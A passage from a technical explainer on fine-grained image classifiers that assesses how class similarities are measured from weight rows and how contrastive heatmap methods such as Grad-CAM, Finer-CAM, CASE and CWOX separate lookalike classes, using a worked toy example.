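A gradient step on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, changes row $c$ in proportion to $(t_c - p_c)f$, where $t_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The $t_c$ and the $p_c$ each sum to 1, so the changes to all the rows sum to zero and leave $m$ unchanged. Under ordinary gradient descent, only weight decay changes $m$, multiplying it by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the decay strength.

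Weight decay can be slow to shrink the mean row $m$. Norrenbrock and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on CUB for 150 passes through the data with a decay strength of 0.0005. With their settings, and cross-entropy as the only loss, the mean row would keep about 40% of its initial length. But it starts out short because 200 random rows largely cancel out, so the shared component is probably small in networks trained this way. Adam, another popular training algorithm, is less safe because it divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's own gradients. The updates to different classes then no longer cancel, and $m$ can drift.

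The average of the off-diagonal entries provides a quick check. For rows of equal length,

$$\text{average similarity} = \frac{K r^2 - 1}{K - 1} \approx r^2$$

where $r$ is the length of the mean row divided by the length of a single row. An average near zero rules out a large shared component.

The weight similarities that Zhang and colleagues measured pass this check. They trained their linear classifiers with Adam, but the average similarity was low. A shared component would have raised all the similarities, so it can't be the main reason each class had a few close neighbours.

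### Features have no fixed scale

The scale of each feature can also be arbitrary. Suppose a network outputs the blue-body feature at ten times its current value and multiplies it by a tenth of the current weight. The logits stay the same, but the toy rows become A = (0.3, 2, 0, 0) and B = (0.3, 0, 1, 0). The similarity between A and B falls from 0.79 to 0.04, while the similarity between B and C rises from 0.10 to 0.30. Subtracting the mean row doesn't undo this.

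*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) analyses this freedom in recommender systems, which predict what a user will like by multiplying the user's vector by an item's vector. An item's vector therefore plays the same role as a class's weight row. One common training objective penalises only the product of the two sets of learned vectors, so it doesn't determine a unique set of similarities between items. In the extreme case where the vectors have as many entries as there are items, one permitted scaling makes every item completely dissimilar to every other.

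Steck and colleagues simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups. Three reasonable scalings of the same trained model gave very different similarity matrices. The similarities are unique when the objective penalises the two sets of vectors separately, much as weight decay does, but it is not known whether they are the best ones. Steck and colleagues analysed only linear models, but they expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems.

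Bouhsine (2026) replied in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that cosine similarity works if training keeps the vectors at length 1, because rescaling would break that constraint. Normalising after training can't remove a scaling the model has already learned. The advice is sensible, but the proof doesn't cover rescalings that stretch one feature and shrink another in a way that leaves the lengths unchanged. For example, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0. Multiplying the first entries by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which still have length 1 but a similarity of 0.5. Many such rescalings are possible in a classifier with 200 classes and 2,048 features. Far fewer are possible if the image features are also normalised during training, because each training image then adds a constraint.

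The derivations above show which measures can change while the logits' order and the probabilities stay the same.

| Similarity measure | Same vector added to every row | Feature rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of weight rows | Changes | Changes |
| Cosine of centred weight rows | Same | Changes |
| Distance between weight rows | Same | Changes |
| Cosine of mean features | Same | Changes |
| Cosine of mean relevances | Changes | Same |
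| Cosine of mean relevances, centred rows | Same | Same |
| Correlation of logits | Changes | Same |
| Correlation of class ranks | Same | Same |

Class ranks are the safest simple choice because they depend only on the order of the logits within each image. This is a better reason to use them than making large groups visible, which is why Alsallakh and colleagues used them. Rescaling does not affect the PCX matrix, which uses mean relevances, but a shared component can.

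### Would more training erase the clusters?

Even a well-chosen measure can't show similarity structure that training has removed. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) describes a process that would remove it. When networks continue training after they stop making errors on the training images, the features of all the images in a class converge on the class mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and equally far apart, and the weight rows align with them. The network ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest to the image's features.

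If this process were complete, every off-diagonal entry of the centred matrix would be $-1/(K-1)$, so a Common Tern would be as far from a Forster's Tern as from a sparrow. A clustering algorithm would still return a tree, but tiny numerical differences would determine its branches.

Networks usually collapse only partially. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes the equal spacing as approximate, and *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) reports that the collapse begins before the training error reaches zero and progresses gradually. The collapse may also fail to carry over to new images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports this for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and describes several settings in which more collapse during training went with worse test performance. It therefore makes sense to compute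 mean features from images the network hasn't trained on, where differences between the class means may survive for longer.

The close neighbours that Zhang and colleagues report are weaker evidence against collapse than they first appear, because the image encoder was kept fixed and its features couldn't collapse. The classifiers on top of it were also far from perfect on some datasets, with an accuracy of 58.4% on CUB and 64.9% on Stanford Cars.

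The ResNet50 that Norrenbrock and colleagues trained on CUB is a better test because they trained the whole network. For the 25 pairs of species with the most similar human descriptions, the two species' weight rows had an average cosine similarity of roughly a third, whereas complete collapse would give −0.005. The average over all pairs isn't reported, so a component shared by all rows could explain part of the difference. To explain all of it, the mean row would have to be more than half as long as a typical row, which is unlikely given how the network was trained. Some similarity structure therefore seems to survive ordinary training on birds.

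### Comparing clusters with mistakes

A confusion matrix records what the classifier does, so it is an obvious check on the clusters, but an accurate classifier makes too few mistakes to fill much of it. Norrenbrock and colleagues' ResNet50 classified 86.6% of the CUB test images correctly, which leaves about 780 errors. The confusion matrix has 39,800 off-diagonal cells, so at least 98% of them must be empty. The matrix can help confirm the closest pairs of classes, but it contains almost no information about how the network relates more distant ones, such as a tern and a sparrow.

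The two matrices can also differ without either being wrong, because similar classes are rarely confused when the feature that separates them is reliable. On an average photograph of A, the toy classifier scores A 2 points higher than B, entirely because of the wing bar. If branches hide the wing bar in a quarter of the photographs, A loses its lead in those, and even a slight sign of a long tail makes the classifier predict B. The similarity between the weight rows is 0.79 with or without the branches.

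Mix-ups depend on how large the margin is compared with how much it varies:

$$z_{ab} = \frac{\text{average of } (y_a - y_b) \text{ over images of } a}{\text{standard deviation of } (y_a - y_b) \text{ over images of } a}$$

If the margins roughly follow a bell curve, a $z_{ab}$ of 2 means that $b$ outscores $a$ on about 2% of the images of $a$. Adding the same vector to every row or rescaling a feature doesn't change $z_{ab}$. We also need to estimate the spread of only one quantity per pair, which we can do reasonably well with 30 images. Unlike a confusion count, $z_{ab}$ reflects how narrowly or comfortably $a$ outscores $b$. It isn't symmetric, though, because images of $a$ may resemble $b$ more than images of $b$ resemble $a$.

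Similarity can also depend on what a photograph shows. Norrenbrock and colleagues' QPM, which describes each class with five features, gave the Rottweiler and the Doberman the same features except for the head. It confused the two breeds in pictures where the head was hidden or at an awkward angle. The black and tan coonhound had the head features of both, and the model confused it with them when little except the head was visible. These mistakes are consistent with the class descriptions, but they are selected examples, and the paper doesn't report how many mistakes fit the pattern.

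### Comparing clusters with human descriptions

Norrenbrock and colleagues also compared class similarities with the attributes that people had recorded for CUB. For each species $c$, they formed a vector $h_c$ of 312 numbers, each giving the fraction of the species' images in which people saw the attribute. They took the set $P$ of the 25 pairs of species with the most similar vectors and defined a score called Structural Grounding:

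$$\text{Structural Grounding} = \frac{\sum_{(a,b)\in P} \cos(w_a, w_b)}{\sum_{(a,b)\in P} \cos(h_a, h_b)}$$

Because ImageNet has no such attributes, they replaced $h_c$ with CLIP's representation of the class name and used more pairs. All the models except the plain ResNet50 are designed to be easier to interpret.

| Model | CUB (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet50 | 34.0 | 17.9 |
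| Sparse final layer on ResNet50 (glm-saga) | 2.5 | 10.3 |
| PIP-Net | 6.7 | – |
| ProtoPool | 13.9 | – |
| SLDD-Model | 29.2 | 36.9 |
| Q-SENN | 23.4 | 33.2 |
| QPM | 47.9 | 34.5 |

QPM's score on the birds means that species in the 25 pairs shared, on average, at most 2.4 of their five features. Two random sets of five features out of the 50 available would share 0.5 on average. The overlap is well above chance, and the model learned it without seeing the attributes. QPM separates one of the pairs, the Shiny Cowbird and the Bronzed Cowbird, by the red eye, the only attribute that separates them in the human annotations.

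But the score measures agreement with people rather than faithfulness to the classifier. PIP-Net scores 6.7 because its features often respond to only one or a few classes, which leaves the classes with little in common. Its similarity matrix may still accurately describe a network that treats two similar birds as unrelated. Likewise, if a network tells two gulls apart by the water behind them, a faithful matrix should show a low similarity, which lowers the score. Norrenbrock and colleagues cropped the CUB images to the bird, so backgrounds probably had less influence than they would in ordinary photographs.

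The choice of pairs is a more serious weakness. CUB has 19,900 pairs of species, but the score uses only the 25 that people find most alike, so a model that gives every pair a high similarity would get an excellent score. Adding (100, 0, 0, 0) to every row of the toy classifier raises all three similarities above 0.999 without changing any predictions. The same kind of change would raise a plain ResNet50's score to about 100%. QPM can't benefit from it, because its weights are all 0 or 1 and each class has exactly five features, so no two classes can have a similarity above 0.8. Ranking all 19,900 pairs by both measures and comparing the rankings would be a fairer test, since the model would also have to get the dissimilar pairs right.

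Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in their ImageNet results. The SLDD-Model, which scored highest, gave 14 pairs of classes a similarity above 99%. It often described a class with one positive weight and one extremely negative weight, so classes with the same negative feature looked almost identical. This makes the classes harder to interpret but can raise the score.

The reference similarities for ImageNet are also poor. CLIP's text representations place "hog" and "tank" closer together than "Rottweiler" and "Doberman", and place "lion" close to "sea lion" because the names share a word. The Rottweiler and Doberman pair ranked only 828th in similarity among all pairs, so Norrenbrock and colleagues extended the test to 1,250 pairs. A model could lose points on this test for correctly treating a hog and a tank as different.

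### Comparing clusters with a taxonomy

Comparing similarities with a biological taxonomy requires neither crowd workers nor a language model. In *Fine-Grained Generalization via Structuralizing Concept and Feature Space*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared weight similarities with the number of taxonomic levels at which two classes match, out of species, genus, family and order. Two species of the same genus match at three levels, and species from different orders match at none. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank all pairs identically, was 0.97 for their method, CFSG, and 0.69 for a baseline without its special structure.

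The correlation of 0.97 is not conclusive because it comes from a small subset of the classes. The paper lists eight species: five from one family, two from another family in the same order, and one from a different order. The taxonomy has only four levels of similarity among their 28 pairs, so the highest possible correlation for those pairs is about 0.95, unless the model's own similarities contain ties. The reported value is higher, so the calculation probably included each species' similarity to itself, which always matches perfectly. With those entries included in an 8 × 8 matrix, even random similarities between different species give an average correlation of about 0.34, which makes the baseline's 0.69 less impressive.

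CFSG also uses the taxonomy during training. It divides the features into common, specific and confounding parts, and encourages similar common features for species with the same parent. The high correlation shows that this training worked, at least for these eight species, but it isn't evidence that an ordinary classifier learns the taxonomy without being given it. The baseline is better evidence for that, but its score comes from the same eight species.

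The separate parts also don't behave as their names suggest. Training pushes the specific features of different species apart, yet the weights for those features correlate with the taxonomy as strongly as the weights for the common features do, at 0.97. Even the confounding part, meant for redundant and random information, reaches 0.91. Because all three parts score so high, this test can't show that they have different functions.

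Better agreement with the taxonomy didn't make CFSG more accurate on ordinary photographs. A version with one feature extractor classified 80.9% of CUB's test photographs correctly, compared with 86.4% for an earlier method that structures only the features. On paintings of the same species, which neither model had seen in training, CFSG was ahead by 0.6 percentage points. Wang and colleagues designed it for such changes of style, so the loss on photographs may be acceptable, but it shows that a classifier can have a more orderly similarity matrix and still be less accurate.

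Wang and colleagues use neural collapse to justify treating the weight rows as class prototypes, since collapse aligns the rows with the class means. But complete collapse would also make all the classes equally far apart, leaving no hierarchy to find. Their argument needs a network that has collapsed enough for its weights to match the means but not enough to erase the differences between pairs. (The figures they call confusion matrices show similarities, not mistakes.)

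### Letting the clusters classify

Comparing clusters with a taxonomy or with human attributes requires an outside judgment about which classes are alike. Another approach is to classify images with the tree of clusters and check whether the predictions match the original classifier's. Each branch can be assigned the average of the weight rows below it, and an image then follows the higher-scoring branch at each split until it reaches a single class.

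In the toy classifier, the original similarities put A and B on one branch and C on the other. The branch for A and B has the average row (3, 1, 0.5, 0). A typical image of B, with features (4, 0, 1, 0), scores 12.5 on that branch and 1 on C. Within the branch, it scores 12 for A and 13 for B, so the tree predicts B, as the original classifier does.

The shifted similarities instead group B and C. The average of their original weight rows is (1.5, 0, 1, 1.5). The same image scores 7 on this branch and 12 on A, so the tree sends a typical image of B to A. Using the shifted weights gives the same result, because they change both branch scores by the same amount. Both trees came from the same classifier, but only one reproduces its decisions on typical images.

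Wan and colleagues tried an early version of this idea with trees built from the classifier's weight rows, but they trained the network further to fit the tree. A stricter test would leave the network unchanged and count how often the tree and the original classifier predict the same class. It would also compare the tree with ones whose classes are randomly shuffled, because a classifier with large margins might get many images right with almost any tree.

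## How can a heatmap show what separates two similar classes?

A similarity matrix can identify two species that a classifier treats almost alike, but it doesn't show which parts of a photograph lead the classifier to choose one over the other. Heatmaps show locations, but the standard ones explain one class at a time and look nearly the same for two similar birds. Several methods address this by subtracting the contribution of a rival class. They differ in how much they subtract and which rival they use.

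### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

The class activation map comes from *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). At position $(u,v)$, its value for class $c$ is

$$L_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_{c,k}\, A_{k,uv}$$

Some networks, such as VGG-16, have further layers after the last feature maps, so no single weight connects a map to a class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the weight with the average gradient, which is the average rate at which the logit changes with the cells of that map:

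$$\alpha_{c,k} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A_{k,uv}}, \qquad L_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_{c,k}\, A_k\Big)$$

Grad-CAM's ReLU sets negative cells to zero. When only average pooling and a linear layer follow the chosen convolutional layer, Grad-CAM gives the positive part of the class activation map, up to a constant factor. The map is coarse, and with VGG-16 it has only 14 × 14 cells. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell is 16 pixels across, and a bird's eye may fill less than one cell.

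Suppose the toy photograph has only four cells. Their feature values, listed below, average to (4, 1, 0.5, 0), as before.

| Cell | Blue body | Wing bar | Long tail | Map for A | Map for B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 5 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Breast | 5 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Wing | 4 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Tail | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| **Average** | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | **14** | **12.5** | **1.5** |

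The average of each map is the logit for its class. The two maps have a cosine similarity of 0.97, but the last column shows that only the wing and the tail affect the choice between A and B.

Selvaraju and colleagues call Grad-CAM class-discriminative, and their main example supports this. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" covers only the cat and the map for "boxer" only the dog. They use a ReLU to remove negative cells, arguing that these probably belong to other categories in the image. But in a photograph of one bird, the evidence for two similar species, A and B, lies on the same bird. The cells that raise A's logit also raise B's, so the ReLU has nothing to remove.

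The problem also occurs with objects other than birds. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows an image of a screwdriver to which GoogLeNet gave a 49% probability of being a screwdriver and a 38% probability of being a syringe. The Grad-CAM maps for the two labels are almost identical, so nobody could tell which is which.

### Subtracting part of the rival

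Finer-CAM, the method of Zhang and colleagues, keeps Grad-CAM's procedure but changes the quantity it explains. It takes the gradient of the target's logit minus a fraction $\gamma$ of the foil's. Since the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, each feature map gets the weight

$$\alpha_{(a,b),k} = \alpha_{a,k} - \gamma\,\alpha_{b,k}$$

With $\gamma = 0$ this is Grad-CAM, and with $\gamma = 1$ it explains the full margin. The default is 0.6. The method doesn't need a photograph of the foil, because both gradients come from the classifier's response to the target image.

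For the toy photograph, the combined weights are A's row minus 0.6 times B's, or (1.2, 2, −0.6, 0). Multiplying them by the feature values gives contributions of 4.8 for the blue body, 2 for the wing bar and −0.3 for the tail. The blue body's contribution is still the largest, even though it adds nothing to the margin.

The wing stands out on the map more clearly than those totals suggest. The cells are 6 for the head, 6 for the breast, 12.8 for the wing and 1.2 for the tail. The wing is brightest because the wing bar puts its whole contribution into one cell, while the blue is spread over all four. Finer-CAM can therefore highlight the right place even when most of the score it explains comes from a shared feature. But a cell's brightness doesn't show its share of the margin. The head is almost half as bright as the wing, yet it does nothing to separate the two species.

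The subtraction has to happen before ReLU. If a cell has the value −1 in A's map and −5 in B's, it favours A by 4 points, but that difference disappears if ReLU sets both values to zero first. Zhang and colleagues tried subtracting the finished maps and found the result noisier.

### Removing a shared direction

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, let the classifier determine how much to subtract. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the target's logit with respect to the feature maps, and let $\bar g$ be the average gradient of the classes that the classifier most often confuses with the target, three by default. CASE removes the part of $g_a$ that lies along $\bar g$:

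$$g_a^{\perp} = g_a - \lambda\,\bar g, \qquad \lambda = \frac{g_a\cdot\bar g}{\lVert\bar g\rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. CASE then multiplies the remaining gradient by the feature maps, sums the results at each position and applies ReLU.

With B as the only contrast class, $\lambda$ is 9/10, so CASE subtracts nine tenths of B's row from A's. The contributions are 1.2 for the blue body, 2 for the wing bar and −0.45 for the tail. The wing bar now contributes the most, and the wing's cell is about six times as bright as the head's.

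Unlike simple subtraction, the projection can erase differences of degree. If one gull's weights were exactly twice another's, the classes would have very different logits on most images, but the remaining gradient would be zero and the map blank. Williamson and colleagues checked 4,774 maps for this problem and found none where the remainder was less than a ten-thousandth of the original gradient. That rules out blank maps in their experiments, but a map could keep only 5% of the gradient, losing most of what separated the classes, and still pass the check.

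CASE also depends on the arbitrary scale of each feature, because it uses the angle between two gradients. Rescaling the blue-body feature tenfold, as in the previous section, doesn't change Finer-CAM's contributions, but it raises CASE's contribution for the blue body from 1.2 to about 11, again far above the wing bar's.

### Explaining the probability

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, propose explaining the target's probability instead of its logit. The probability already depends on every rival, so its gradient contains a contrast without anyone having to choose a foil. For a linear final layer,

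$$\frac{\partial p_a}{\partial f_k} = p_a(1-p_a)\Big(w_{a,k} - \sum_{s\neq a}\beta_s\, w_{s,k}\Big), \qquad \beta_s = \frac{p_s}{1-p_a}$$

The rivals' shares $\beta_s$ add up to 1, and the strongest rival gets the largest share. In the toy photograph, B's share is 99.999%, so the terms in brackets give contributions of almost exactly 0, 2 and −0.5, as in the full margin between A and B.

The factor in front, 0.15 here, scales the whole map without changing its pattern, and it approaches zero as the network becomes certain. The bracketed term is the gradient of the log-odds, $\log\frac{p_a}{1-p_a}$, so explaining the log-odds gives the same pattern without the tiny values this factor causes. Wang and Wang also leave out Grad-CAM's ReLU, because the negative cells show what counts against the target.

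In one example, a classifier gave a photograph of a Black-footed Albatross a 73% probability of being a Northern Fulmar and a 22% probability of being an albatross. Blurring the pixels that Grad-CAM marked as negative for "albatross" lowered the albatross probability to 1%, when it should have raised it. Blurring the negative pixels of the contrastive map instead raised the albatross probability to 84%.

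They repeated this kind of test on five fine-grained datasets, using photographs where the second-ranked class had a probability above 10%. They kept the regions with positive values for one of the top two classes, blurred the rest, and measured that class's share of the two classes' combined probability. On CUB with VGG-16, the second-ranked class started with an average share of 29%. This rose to 41% when they kept its ordinary Grad-CAM regions and to 78% when they kept its contrastive regions, usually enough to overtake the first-ranked class. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) obtained similar numbers in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*.

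This test favors the contrastive map because it explains nearly the same quantity that the test measures, while Grad-CAM explains the logit. The experiment is good evidence that the highlighted regions influence the choice between the two classes, but weaker evidence that ordinary Grad-CAM is wrong about the logit.

### Averaging the rivals or taking the strongest

Wang and Wang compare their rule with two simpler ones. Max contrast subtracts the strongest rival in full, which gives the margin. Mean contrast subtracts the plain average of all the other classes. On CUB, mean contrast produced maps almost identical to Grad-CAM's, and the algebra explains why. If $m$ is the mean weight row of $K$ classes, then

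$$w_a - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{s\neq a} w_s = \frac{K}{K-1}\,(w_a - m)$$

Mean contrast is therefore centring multiplied by a constant. It removes what all the classes share, but not what two similar species share with each other. If the rows already average to nearly zero, it changes almost nothing. In the toy example, it gives the blue body 6 points and the wing bar 2.

Contrastive layer-wise relevance propagation, an early contrastive method, has a similar weakness. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) found that layer-wise relevance propagation gave almost the same map for every class, even for classes picked at random. They attributed this to the pattern of active and inactive units, which is the same whichever class the method starts from. To fix this, they constructed an opposite class, such as "non-zebra", by dividing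 the target's score equally among all the other classes, and subtracted that class's relevance from the target's.

Splitting the subtracted score equally gives an irrelevant class as much weight as a close rival. In the toy photograph, C has a logit of only 0.5 but receives half of the subtracted score. All of C's half goes to the tail, whose relevance falls to −7.28, although the tail reduces A's margin over B by only 0.5. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) raises the same objection and illustrates it with a small network in which equal penalties shift the relevance to the wrong input.

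Wang and Wang criticise max contrast for ignoring the third-ranked class and for producing exactly inverse maps for the top two. The first objection matters when explaining why the network chose class A over all the others. For a comparison between two species, A and B, the inverse maps are correct, because anything that favours A over B must count equally against B.

### Which rules ignore a shared component?

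Apart from relevance propagation, all these rules combine the classes' weight rows. Each multiplies the row of class $s$ by some number $\theta_s$ and adds up the results. Adding the same vector $v$ to every row, which changes no probability, changes the combination by

$$\Big(\sum_s \theta_s\Big)\,v$$

The change disappears for every $v$ only if the multipliers sum to zero. The table shows each rule's contributions for the toy photograph, first with the original rows and then after subtracting 3 from every class's blue-body weight. The contributions are listed in the order blue body, wing bar, tail, and the softmax row omits the common factor.

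| Rule | Multipliers for A, B, C | Sum | Original rows | Shifted rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 12, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 0 |
| Finer-CAM, γ = 0.6 | 1, −0.6, 0 | 0.4 | 4.8, 2, −0.3 | 0, 2, −0.3 |
| CASE, with B as contrast | 1, −0.9, 0 | 0.1 | 1.2, 2, −0.45 | 0, 2, 0 |
| Mean contrast | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 6, 2, −0.5 | 6, 2, −0.5 |
| Softmax gradient | 1, −1.00, −0.00 | 0 | 0, 2, −0.5 | 0, 2, −0.5 |
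| Full margin | 1, −1, 0 | 0 | 0, 2, −0.5 | 0, 2, −0.5 |

This shift improves the first three rules only by luck. Adding 3 to the blue-body weights instead would double the blue body's contribution under Finer-CAM to 9.6. The shift also changes CASE's multiplier for B from −0.9 to 0, because the shifted rows of A and B are perpendicular.

The classifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained seem to have only a small shared component, so it probably did little harm to their maps. When a classifier's weight rows have a large shared component, subtracting the mean row before applying Finer-CAM solves the problem. In the toy example, this gives 1.6, 1.73 and −0.43, and the wing bar narrowly ranks first.

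A good contrast must ignore the shift, but that isn't enough, since mean contrast ignores it and still falls short. None of these rules can highlight a feature that the photograph lacks, either. A typical photograph of B has the features (4, 0, 1, 0) and scores 13 points for B and 12 for A. B scores higher partly because the photograph has no wing bar, which would have given A two more points. But every rule multiplies the wing bar's weight by zero, so the map shows only the tail.

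### How much does Finer-CAM help?

Zhang and colleagues tested Finer-CAM on five fine-grained datasets: CUB, Stanford Cars, a collection of 525 bird species, and collections of aircraft and fish. They again used linear classifiers on top of CLIP. For each photograph, they compared the target class with its three most similar classes and averaged the three sets of weights before applying ReLU.

They scored the maps with a measure called relative confidence drop. Let $p_a$ and $p_b$ be the probabilities of the target and its most similar class, and let an asterisk mark the probabilities after masking the brightest pixels. Then

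$$RD = (p_a - p_a^{*}) - (p_b - p_b^{*})$$

The relative drop is the amount by which the target's lead shrinks. Removing the wing bar from the toy photograph gives a relative drop of 0.88, because B overtakes A. Removing the blue body gives a drop of only 0.10.

The table gives the relative drop after masking the brightest 5% of pixels (higher is better). The deletion score is the average confidence in the target as the test removes more and more of the picture (lower is better).

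| Dataset | Relative drop, Grad-CAM | Relative drop, Finer-CAM | Deletion, Grad-CAM | Deletion, Finer-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds-525 | 0.174 | 0.192 | 0.079 | 0.076 |
| CUB | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Stanford Cars | 0.055 | 0.060 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| FishVista | 0.177 | 0.193 | 0.037 | 0.039 |
| Aircraft | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.039 | 0.039 |

The relative drop rose by roughly a tenth on four datasets and by a sixth on the aircraft dataset. The improvement is modest but consistent, though the paper gives no error bars. Adding the comparison to two other heatmap methods, Layer-CAM and Score-CAM, also raised the 5% score on every dataset. With CLIP replaced by DINOv2, a network trained on images without captions, the score rose in 14 of 15 cases.

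Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why the deletion scores barely moved. First, the deletion curve covers the whole image, while the distinguishing details fill only a small part of it. Second, the curve follows only the target's confidence and ignores similar classes. The first reason is more convincing, because the target's confidence is a softmax probability and so already depends on the similar classes. If nearly all the probability belongs to $a$ and $b$, whatever one loses the other gains, and the relative drop is twice the ordinary drop. In the toy example, removing the wing bar lowers A's probability by 0.44, half the relative drop of 0.88. The paper's tests of $\gamma$ fit this reading, since the ordinary and relative drops at 5% followed similar trends.

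Finer-CAM also put more of its heat inside the box that marks the bird, with the share on CUB rising from 58% to 63%. In one example, Grad-CAM highlighted a beach, and the comparison with a similar species removed that highlight because the similar species also appeared on beaches. Removing the background is right when both species share it. But when a classifier relies on the background to separate two species, a faithful map would highlight the background and score worse on this measure.

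As another check, Zhang and colleagues compared the classifier's map for a pair of CUB species with maps that CLIP produced from written descriptions of the attributes that differ most between the two species. In one example the classifier's map matched CLIP's map for the crest, and in another it matched the map for the blue around the head. A match is useful because it suggests a name for the highlighted region, but it shows only that the two maps cover the same place. The paper presents two examples and doesn't measure how often the maps agree.

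### Choosing how much to subtract

As $\gamma$ increases, the heat moves from the whole bird to small details. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Birds-525, the relative drop rose quickly with $\gamma$, peaked at $\gamma = 0.8$ and then fell slightly. They chose $\gamma = 0.6$ after also considering the ordinary confidence drop.

The full margin didn't score best, even though it determines the ratio of the two probabilities. One possible reason is that a full subtraction leaves few positive cells. In the toy photograph, only the wing remains at $\gamma = 1$. If fewer than 5% of a map's pixels are positive, the test has to include pixels that the map doesn't rank to reach 5%. The experiments don't establish whether this happened.

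When $\gamma$ is above 1, the method penalises shared features. At $\gamma = 2$, every cell of the toy map is negative, so ReLU sets them all to zero and the map is blank. Zhang and colleagues tried this value on real photographs and found that the maps concentrated on even smaller details.

A user who wants to know what decided between two classes should set $\gamma$ to 1, where the unclipped map sums to the margin. A smaller value helps keep the outline of the bird visible, but the resulting map mixes two explanations.

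### Choosing the foil

Changing the comparison class can move the heat to a different part of the bird. For an Andean Siskin, a small finch, Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary Grad-CAM highlighted the yellow neck and chest, but the three most similar species also have yellow on the body. The heat moved to the wing when they compared the siskin with the Patagonian Sierra Finch, to the head with the Canary, and to the back with the Bananaquit.

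The closest foil also gave the best relative drop. On Birds-525, the drop was 0.198 with the second-ranked prediction as the foil, 0.178 with the third and 0.174 with the fourth, which is no better than Grad-CAM. Averaging the foils gave 0.192. The paper acknowledges that this measure favors the second-ranked class because it uses that class as the rival. Averaging the foils gave the best deletion score.

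Averaging foils can also bring back features that the comparison was meant to remove. If the toy comparison uses both B and C as foils at $\gamma = 0.6$, the blue body's contribution rises from 4.8 to 8.4, because C has no blue to subtract.

Weight similarity is one way to choose foils. It gives a fixed list for each class and needs no test images, but it depends on the arbitrary shift and scale of the weights. With the shifted toy rows, B's nearest neighbour is C, so the method would explain why a typical B is not a C and highlight the blue body. Comparing B with A would highlight the tail instead.

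Williamson and colleagues instead choose the classes that the network most often confuses with the target on held-out images. This choice reflects the classifier's behaviour and isn't affected by how training divided the weights. However, it is difficult to apply when the network makes few mistakes. Norrenbrock and colleagues' ResNet50 made only about four per bird species, so a single photograph could determine each entry in a list of the three most confused species. A species with no errors would have no list. Williamson and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may fail with little data.

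The choice also depends on the purpose of the explanation. Someone who wants to know how the classifier separates lookalikes needs the most similar pairs, even if the classifier never confuses them, while someone investigating errors needs the confused classes. The standardised margin $z_{ab}$ from the previous section is a useful compromise because it doesn't depend on mistakes.

The number of contrast classes seems to matter less in CASE. Williamson and colleagues tried one, three, five and ten, and found little systematic difference. They conclude that a few classes supply most of the contrast. The average gradient could also mainly capture something common to many classes, so that adding more classes would hardly change its direction. Their experiments used ImageNet and CIFAR-100, where a bird's tenth-nearest rival may be less similar to it than in a dataset of 200 bird species.

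For a single photograph, the simplest class to compare against is the one with the second-highest logit, but this can go wrong when the picture contains more than one object. Xie and colleagues show a picture for which ResNet50 gave "cello" 84%, "acoustic guitar" 8%, "banjo" 4% and "violin" 2%. The guitar is a separate object in the other half of the picture. The alternative label for the cello itself is "violin", which ranks only fourth.

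### Grouping the rivals first

To find such competitors, Xie and colleagues group the classes before comparing them. Their method, CWOX, runs the classifier on the training images, lists the top labels for each one, and groups labels that often appear together. This uses the classifier's uncertainty as well as its mistakes, so it has much more data than a confusion matrix. CWOX grouped screwdrivers with syringes, although WordNet places them far apart. It also grouped computer mice with keyboards, which look nothing alike but often appear together on desks.

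For a new image, CWOX keeps the few labels that account for 95% of the probability, up to five, and divides them into their groups. It then works in two stages. Let $H_G$ be an ordinary heatmap for a whole group $G$, treated as a single class, and let $H_{\text{rest}}$ be the map for all the other groups combined. The first stage finds where the evidence for the group lies:

$$\hat H_G = \mathrm{ReLU}(H_G - H_{\text{rest}})$$

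Within that region, the second stage compares class $c$ with the other members of its group:

$$\hat H_c = \mathrm{ReLU}(H_c - H_{G\setminus c}) \quad \text{wherever } \hat H_G > 0$$

In the instrument picture, the first stage separates the two halves. The second stage highlights the bottom of the body for "cello" against "violin", and the middle of the strings for "violin" against "cello".

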